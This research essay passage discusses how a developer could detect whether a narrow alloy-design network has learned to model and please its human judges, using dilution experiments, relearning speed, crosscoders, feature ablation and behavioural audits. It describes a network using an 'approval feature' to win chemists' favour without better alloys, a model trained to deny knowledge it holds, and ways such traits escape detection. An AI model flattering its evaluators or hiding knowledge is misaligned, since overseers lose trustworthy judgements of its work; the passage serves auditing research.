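In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats, because ordinary models improved at king safety much faster than models trained without king-safety targets. The table shows the effect of 1% at both stages. A score pooled over many positions shows only 55% to 67% of the shift in a single position, so I use 60% in the lower row.

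| Effect of keeping 1% instead of none | Early, τ = 0.15 | Late, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| In a single position | 0.06 logits | 0.51 logits |
| In the pooled score | 0.04 logits | 0.31 logits |

The early trace would be very hard to see. Marosi and Antal fitted a curve to some of their ordinary models and used it to predict others with different seeds or sizes. The median error was 0.031 logits, nearly as large as the trace. The formula is also too imprecise for such a small difference. For the 64-million-parameter model that kept 1% of the targets, it predicted an average shift of −2.02 logits, but the measured shift was −2.12. The late trace is about ten times the median error, so a few runs should reveal it.

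Measurements of other skills may be noisier. In the experiment on capitals, the shifts measured with two different seeds differed by 0.31 logits, as much as the late trace in chess. A developer with only one network of each kind couldn't have distinguished a trace of that size from the effect of changing the seed.

Turning the formula round gives a detection limit. If the smallest shift she can reliably detect is δ, the smallest detectable fraction is

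*f* = τ(e^δ − 1).

With δ = 0.2, this is 3.3% when τ is 0.15 and 0.33% when τ is 0.015. Small traces therefore become easier to detect as models improve, whereas the convergence of capable networks towards similar representations would have the opposite effect. The direct measurements agree with the formula, in that the gap between an ordinary chess model and one with none of the targets grew by 1.39 logits between 2.6 and 1.8 nats.

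None of these experiments withheld knowledge about people, and τ could be quite different for it, as one of the chess results suggests. The researchers trained some models only on games without a check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for ordinary models. From positions without a check, they had learned almost everything that ordinary models learn about which legal reply a person would choose. Similarly, if an alloy designer can learn chemists' general tastes from the measurements, τ will be high for those tastes and a few leftover verdicts will be hard to detect. One referee's private dislike of rhenium would probably have a low τ, because little else in the data would reveal it.

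One per cent of the replies to check is about 0.07% of all the moves in the training data, so a developer should state whether her dose is a share of the human records or of the whole corpus.

### Do larger models show larger gaps?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text had a greater effect on larger models. Marosi and Antal explain this by noting that τ falls as background loss falls, and larger models usually reach a lower background loss. They saw no clear trend in τ with model size at the same background loss. On this account, a reference's sensitivity depends on how well it has learned everything else, so a small reference trained for longer could be as sensitive as a larger one.

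Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the models trained with viral proteins, but only by 0.071 in those trained without them. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

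In another test, they trained linear probes on the models' attention weights, which determine how much each position in a sequence draws on every other, to predict which parts of a folded protein touch. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the probes' precision by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion. This test of the models' internals is closer to what the alloy developer wants to measure than a behavioural score is, and it supports the same conclusion.

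But the effect was uneven. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the total loss in prediction among the virus families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models had also learned this family best. A probe set without retroviruses would have shown a much smaller effect of filtering. The alloy developer could similarly miss a trace if her network had learned the habits of one prolific referee and her probes covered only the others. The main error bars in the protein study measure variation between proteins or laboratory tests, so they don't show how much changing the seed would have altered the results.

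### Timing how fast a network learns

A network's learning speed could also serve as a detector. Marosi and Antal took chess models trained without any of the targets for king safety, put the targets back, and counted the tokens each model needed before it assigned 60% of its probability to legal replies. The best saved copy from each run needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% as many tokens as a new network. The range is 3.1% to 7.5% if the count includes the preparatory steps that restart training, which contained none of the returned targets.

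To check whether these models would learn any rule quickly, the researchers also taught them a scrambled one. They relabelled the moves according to a fixed scheme, so the right answers were consistent but unrelated to escaping check. A new network learned the scrambled rule about as fast as the real one. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so most of their advantage was specific to king safety.

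The alloy developer could try the same on her candidate by training one copy on referees' real verdicts and another on verdicts altered so that each referee has another referee's dislikes, then comparing how fast they learn. If the copy trained on the real verdicts learned much faster, the candidate would already have had something useful for predicting referees.

However, that would show only that the candidate was ready to learn, not that it had learned from referees before. The chess models were ready to learn king safety although they had never been trained to predict a reply to check. Such replies had at least appeared in their training text, but models can be ready without even that exposure. Marosi and Antal also trained 12 models after removing all the documents they could identify on astronomy, in Chinese, or containing the programming language Rust. When they restored the documents,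 11 of the models recovered half of the lost accuracy with 1.9% to 7.5% of the material that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. The candidate might likewise learn referees' dislikes quickly because it has already learned a lot about alloys.

Past exposure speeds up learning further, so the useful comparison is with no-human references at the same background loss. Two chess models that had kept 3% of the targets needed only about a quarter as much training as models that had kept none. From the same starting score, models that had never learned king safety needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned it and then lost it. On web text, the never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so past exposure did not always help.

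A variant of the test is better at finding knowledge that someone has suppressed. The researchers took ordinary chess models and made them unlearn king safety by training them to get it wrong. They then resumed normal training but left out the king-safety targets. Within 12 steps, the models' competence at king safety had returned to between 0.81 and 0.91, while models that had never learned the skill changed by less than 0.03. If the developer suspects that someone has similarly suppressed a downloaded candidate's knowledge of people, she could train it briefly on metallurgy alone and check whether its predictions about people improve. A negative result would prove little, because molecule models that had lost a skill through lack of practice hardly recovered under the same treatment.

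Findings differ on how the amount of training needed for relearning changes with model size. Marosi and Antal report that Rathi and Radford's filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones after less than 0.2% of the original training tokens, and that this share fell as models grew. The share rose with size in the protein models. Recovering the ability to predict viral sequences took only $47 to $79 of computing for the largest of these, but that was several times the cost for the next size down. The share showed no trend with size in the models trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese.

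The choice of target may explain part of this. Maiwald and colleagues required each filtered model to match an unfiltered model of the same size, so the target rose with model size. The chess experiments used one fixed target for every size. A developer who wants to compare a candidate with smaller reference models should therefore choose a fixed target and check that the reference models can reach it.

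### A dilution experiment

The alloy developer can measure her detection limit by training networks on known amounts of human records, much as a chemist tests an instrument on samples containing known amounts of a substance. She would train several networks with different seeds on each of 0%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 100% of the notebooks, comments and verdicts. She would replace whatever she left out with the same amount of non-human material.

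Each seed should get a different random sample of the human records. If every network at the 1% dose had the same few notebooks, the result might depend on whether those notebooks included an opinionated referee. The experimenter should also dilute the ceramics data in the same steps, as a control.

She then calculates one score for each network, such as how well it predicts verdicts when chemists approved an alloy that failed its test. This score is measured in logits above the average network trained without human records. In the invented results below, the scores follow the formula for single positions with τ = 0.05, and scores at the same dose have a standard deviation of 0.05.

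| Human records kept | Average score | Networks scoring above 0.082 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 11% |
| 0.3% | 0.06 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.18 | 98% |
| 3% | 0.47 | Almost all |

The threshold of 0.082 is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and only 5% of networks without human records exceed it by chance. The detection limit is the dose at which 95% of networks exceed it. The average score at that dose has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, or about 0.165, and the formula gives

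*f* = 0.05 × (e^0.165 − 1) ≈ 0.9%.

With real results, she would fit a curve through the measured scores and read off the dose where it crosses 0.165.

This limit applies to testing a single network, as she must do with the candidate. If she only wants to know whether a dose changes networks on average, she can detect smaller amounts by comparing the means of several runs. She could very probably distinguish the average of 20 networks trained at the 0.3% dose from the average of 20 trained with no human data, even though two-thirds of the individual networks at that dose would pass as having none.

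The networks trained without human records need the most seeds, because the threshold depends on how much they vary. If she estimates the standard deviation from five of them, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times her estimate, and the detection limit could be 0.5% to 3%. With 20, the limit would plausibly be between 0.7% and 1.4%. Twenty networks at zero and five at each of the other six doses would make a total of 50.

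She can save copies of the same 50 networks during training and repeat the measurement at several background losses, to see whether the limit falls as the networks improve, as it did for king safety. She can also use these networks to measure a separate limit for every detector, including CKA, crosscoder features and the speed of learning. A behavioural test might detect 1% of the records while a crosscoder needs 10%, in which case a network with no exclusive features could still have been trained on a fair amount of human data.

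The curve can then give a rough estimate of how much human data the candidate learned from. A score of 0.30 would correspond to about 1.7% of the human records, or between 1.1% and 2.5% allowing for two standard deviations of seed variation. A score of 0.05 falls below the threshold, so she could say that the candidate probably learned from less than about 1% of the records, but not that it learned from none. Both estimates assume that the candidate has the same design as the references and learned from similar records. The similarity of the records matters because a hundred unusually frank notebooks might produce the same score as a thousand dull ones.

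## Would a difference show that the model reasons about humans?

A dilution curve can estimate how much human data the candidate learned from, but the developer also wants to know whether the network uses what it learned about chemists when it designs an alloy. Suppose she gets the clearest possible positive result, in which a crosscoder finds the same feature in the candidate and all five human-data references but in none of the five no-human references. The feature is active on alloys that chemists have called promising, and it recurs every time she retrains the crosscoder. The random-removal references also have it, so removing data doesn't by itself explain why the no-human references lack it.

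A difference would still not be enough to conclude that the network reasons about people. That conclusion combines four claims, and each can be true while the ones below it are false.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature responds to something about people | Pairs of inputs that differ for a person but not for the metal |
| The network learned it from human data | Retraining without that data |
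| The feature affects the network's output | Amplifying or removing it |
| The feature affects the alloys the network designs | Removing it while the network designs alloys |

### Approval or strength?

Alloys that chemists call promising are often strong, so the feature might represent strength rather than the chemists' verdicts. The developer can distinguish these possibilities using cases where the chemists were wrong. If the feature is active on alloys that the chemists approved but that cracked at 600 °C, and inactive on alloys that they rejected but that held, it matches the chemists' verdicts and not the test results.

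The network could still represent something that only correlates with the verdicts, such as the presence of common elements. If it reads reports, the researcher can check by keeping the alloy fixed and changing only the reader or the wording. If it receives only compositions, she can't distinguish a preference for familiar elements from a representation of the people who have that preference.

She should also check that her label for the feature isn't too narrow. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken considered whether their Communist Party feature in Qwen might represent propaganda in general. When they amplified it while asking about other countries, Qwen started writing about the Chinese Communist Party. The alloy developer could amplify the approval feature in reports meant for an automated reviewer with different preferences. If the designs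 shift towards those preferences, the feature represents pleasing whoever reads the report, which is closer to general agent modelling.

### Where the feature came from

A crosscoder can't establish where a feature came from, and Anthropic leaves open whether the developers of Llama and Qwen added the political features deliberately. Matched references narrow down the origin, but they show only that human data produced the feature in the references. The candidate might have learned a similar feature from another source, such as a database that lists mostly popular compounds.

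The direct test is to retrain the candidate without its human data, which for a narrow network costs about as much as one more reference. If she can't do that, she can use training data attribution, a group of methods that, as Barez and colleagues explain, link a model's behaviour to particular training examples without retraining it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply the idea to single components of a network. They give each training example *z* the score

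influence(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*f*.

*L*(*z*) is the training loss on the example, *f* measures how well the component does its job, and **H** is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. All the derivatives are with respect to the component's parameters. A high score means that giving the example more weight in training should raise *f*.

The score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues checked it by retraining language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They mainly studied induction heads, components that continue repeated sequences. Removing high-scoring examples, up to 10% of the training examples, suppressed or delayed these heads, while removing the same number of random examples had a negligible effect. Repeating the high-scoring examples made the heads appear sooner.

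With enough training, though, the heads reached similar scores whichever examples the researchers had removed or repeated, so the examples mainly affected how fast the heads formed. Removing the most influential notebooks might also only delay the approval feature, so the developer should check for it again late in training. The model's knowledge of a referee's private dislike of rhenium probably depends more on a few documents than the approval feature does.

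The influential examples also didn't look like anything a person would have picked. Many were repetitive fragments of XML, LaTeX or meaningless characters. The developer shouldn't assume that the network learned about chemists from the frankest notebooks, because it may have learned more from thousands of nearly identical verdict forms.

Even if the retraining test succeeds, human data may only have changed how the alloy designer represents something it would have learned anyway, because an exclusive feature reflects how a model represents a concept. A researcher can check whether the no-human references favour the same alloys as the candidate. If they do, removing human data removed the direction but left the preference for those alloys intact.

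### Representing something without using it

A network can represent a property that has no effect on its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for reading a network's internals can be used to distinguish such properties from those that do affect its decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow its own hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. Every input listed ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, but the rule used only one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one of the tools, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

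When the models had not been trained to explain their rules, agents without a tool predicted 75.0% of decisions correctly. Agents using features from a sparse autoencoder predicted 74.9%. Those using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, predicted 77.9%, and those using a refined version called relevance patching predicted 79.7%.

Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depended on. For relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores. For the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words, it accounted for only 2%, while the identity of the field accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly showed what was in the model's input, whether or not the model used it. The dictionaries didn't help, perhaps partly because they dated from before the researchers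 planted the rules. Still, an approval feature could be active during design without affecting the result.

Amplifying the feature tests whether later layers respond to it, and removing it tests whether the network used it for a given input. For Llama's American exceptionalism feature, amplification had a clear effect but suppression had none. The feature may not have been active on those prompts, or other features may have produced the same behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found features that were easy to interpret but had no consistent effect when used for steering, including one in Qwen for the Falun Gong movement. They suspect that such features accompany broader ones that affect the output.

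### Removing the feature during design

To find out whether the feature matters for the network's actual job, the developer has to remove it while the network is designing alloys. If **v** is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, she replaces each activation **h** with

**h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**.

This leaves the activation with no component along **v**. She then makes the designs and gives them to chemists who don't know which version of the network produced them. As a control, she removes a random direction along which the activations vary about as much as they do along **v**. These results, for 1,000 designs each, are invented.

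| Network | Chemists approve | Alloy passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | 60% |
| Approval feature removed | 50% | 60% |
| Random direction removed | 69% | 59% |

The chemists liked the designs less but the alloys were just as good, so the network was using the feature to win approval. If approval and alloy quality had both fallen, the feature would probably have been about quality. If neither had changed, the network either didn't need the feature for this task or had another way to get the same result.

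Designs like those in the table would confirm the developer's worry about flattery. They wouldn't show that the network represents chemists as people with beliefs, since a learned bias toward certain elements could have the same effect. To test whether it does, she could vary what the chemist knows. A network that models beliefs should rely less on a reassuring appearance when she adds to its input that the chemist has already seen the furnace results.

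### How a human model can go unnoticed

A comparison can also find no human-related feature in a candidate that does model people, for instance because the candidate may build a concept about people out of general features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second dictionary on the directions in a first one, and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The candidate might similarly represent a cautious referee as a combination of "expert", "reads reports" and "rejects uncertain results". Reference models trained on records of automated reviewers could have all three features, so none would look exclusive to the candidate. The developer would have to examine which features the candidate combines when a referee is involved.

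A concept may also be spread over many directions. If the 20-point drop in approval came equally from 50 directions, and their effects added up, removing one would lower approval by only 0.4 points, while chance alone would typically move the difference by about 2 points with 1,000 designs per version. She should therefore remove groups of weak candidate features together, and compare the result with removing equally large groups of other features. A concept too rare to get a place in the dictionary won't appear among the candidates unless she adds more text about it to the dictionary's training data.

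The network may learn about a person from its input. If an engineer pastes a referee's last three reports into a request, the network can infer that the referee dislikes rhenium without having learned anything about him in training. A reference model trained on non-human agents might do this too. Probes that don't include such reports would miss this ability.

The candidate may also have learned about people after its main training, for example when chemists rated its early designs. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues further trained a language model on answers that all assumed a user of one gender, and trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. Its activations still contained strong signs of that knowledge during the denials. If the developer's references copy only the main stage of the candidate's training, they will lack whatever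 the candidate learned later, and the relevant features will appear only in the candidate.

If she has a copy of the candidate from before the later training, she can subtract its activations from the final model's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for 33 narrowly finetuned models, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the finetuning and over 30 times better at identifying its details. But the researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, and mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data mostly removed them. So if the chemists' ratings were a small part of a larger mixture, finding no trace would be weak evidence.

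### How far a result should change her mind

The value of a result depends on how often the comparison detects a human model that exists and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose the developer thinks it 50% likely that her candidate models chemists. The comparison detects such a model 80% of the time, and gives a positive result for 30% of networks without one. After a positive result, the probability is

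(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

After a negative result, it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%.

Neither result is conclusive. A one-in-five chance that the network knows how to please its judges may still be too high for someone who relies on the judges' approval. The next table shows how better controls would change these probabilities, again starting from 50%.

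| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | After a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

Reducing false alarms mainly makes a positive result more convincing. The controls for false alarms are several seeds of each reference, a reference trained with random data removed, one trained without data on ceramics, and one trained on non-human agents. Paired inputs help to exclude features for grammar or page layout, and testing the effect of removing a feature during design excludes features that the network doesn't use.

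Raising the detection rate mainly makes a negative result more reassuring. To raise it, she needs probes in which a model of chemists would be useful, more human text in the dictionary's training data, references large enough to learn what the candidate may have learned, and a check on later training. Some measures affect both rates. For example, reserving part of a crosscoder for exclusive features finds more real ones but usually more false ones too. If it raised detection to 95% but false alarms to 60%, as in the bottom row, a positive result would be weaker evidence than before.

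She can estimate the rates by testing extra reference models as if they were candidates. If 6 of 20 new no-human references give a positive result, her estimate of the false-alarm rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If the detection rate is 80%, the probability after a positive result would then be between 60% and 87%.

A second positive result is stronger evidence if it comes from a different kind of test than if it comes from repeating the comparison. Two independent positive results would raise the probability from 50% to about 88%, but repeated comparisons may not be independent. If the false alarms come from the English in the notebooks, every crosscoder trained on the same references will tend to produce the same false alarms.

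### Is it better to look inside?

Behavioural tests are an obvious alternative, and they do well in recent comparisons. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic ways to describe how language models differ. The researchers gave each pair of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the simple method, another language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt. The researchers then grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group. In the dictionary method, a separate "reader" model processed the answers, and a sparse autoencoder showed which of the reader's features were active more often for one model's answers.

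Both methods produced statements such as "model A uses more tables". On 500 new prompts, a language model judged whether each statement applied and, if so, to which model. Kempf and colleagues called a statement accurate if it picked out the right model when it applied. They tested three pairs of models: a Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice, a Gemma model before and after training to assume a female user, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

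The two methods scored about equally on accuracy, on how often their statements applied, and on how interesting the statements were, as rated by language models. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the Qwen and Gemma pairs. On the Gemini pair, it was 63% for the simple method and 72% for the dictionary. The simple method described broader behaviour, while the dictionary tended to identify particular words and symbols. Only the simple method detected that the retrained Qwen model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

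This experiment sets a baseline that a crosscoder should have to beat, since comparing outputs is much simpler. It didn't test crosscoders themselves, because the dictionary described the reader's activations and neither method examined the internals of the models being compared.

Both methods missed the assumption that the user was female. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The assumption appeared when they asked what to wear to a wedding. So behavioural tests can miss knowledge about people if the prompts rarely call for it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. Results from Cywiński and colleagues support this, although the most effective methods in their study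 worked by writing the start of the model's answer.

Other tests also favour behavioural methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for identifying planted behaviours in 56 language models. The best behavioural tools identified the behaviour in 52% to 58% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can improve predictions of a model's yes-or-no answers. The best achievable accuracy rises by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information the tool adds about an answer beyond the model's earlier answers and explanations. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can therefore raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. When the models explained their rules honestly, agents that read the explanations did better (81.8%) than agents with the best internal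 tool (79.4%).

An alloy-design model that doesn't converse can't explain its designs, answer questions about chemists, or complete a confession that someone else has started. In *Pando*, gradients helped with some models, including those without trained explanations. The developer could use gradients to measure how strongly a design depends on an input such as the reviewer's name.

In other ways, its behaviour is easier to test than a chatbot's. A simulator can supply millions of requests, and a furnace test can show whether an alloy is good without relying on human judgement. The developer could collect pairs of alloys with the same tested strength, one familiar to chemists and one unfamiliar, and record which one the network chooses. If the candidate chooses the familiar alloy 65% of the time and the no-human references choose it 50% to 54% of the time, she has evidence of a learned preference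 without examining the inside of any network. She still needs the references, because a preference for familiar alloys can also come from the measurements.

Outputs reveal less about knowledge that the network has but isn't using. A network might favour familiar alloys only when its input shows that a chemist, not a simulator, will judge the design. If none of the test requests includes that information, even millions of them won't reveal the preference. Comparing the networks' internals could find the feature behind it before anyone thinks of the right request, but only if the probe inputs activate that feature. When a crosscoder suggests such a feature, the inputs that activate it most strongly can serve as new behavioural tests.
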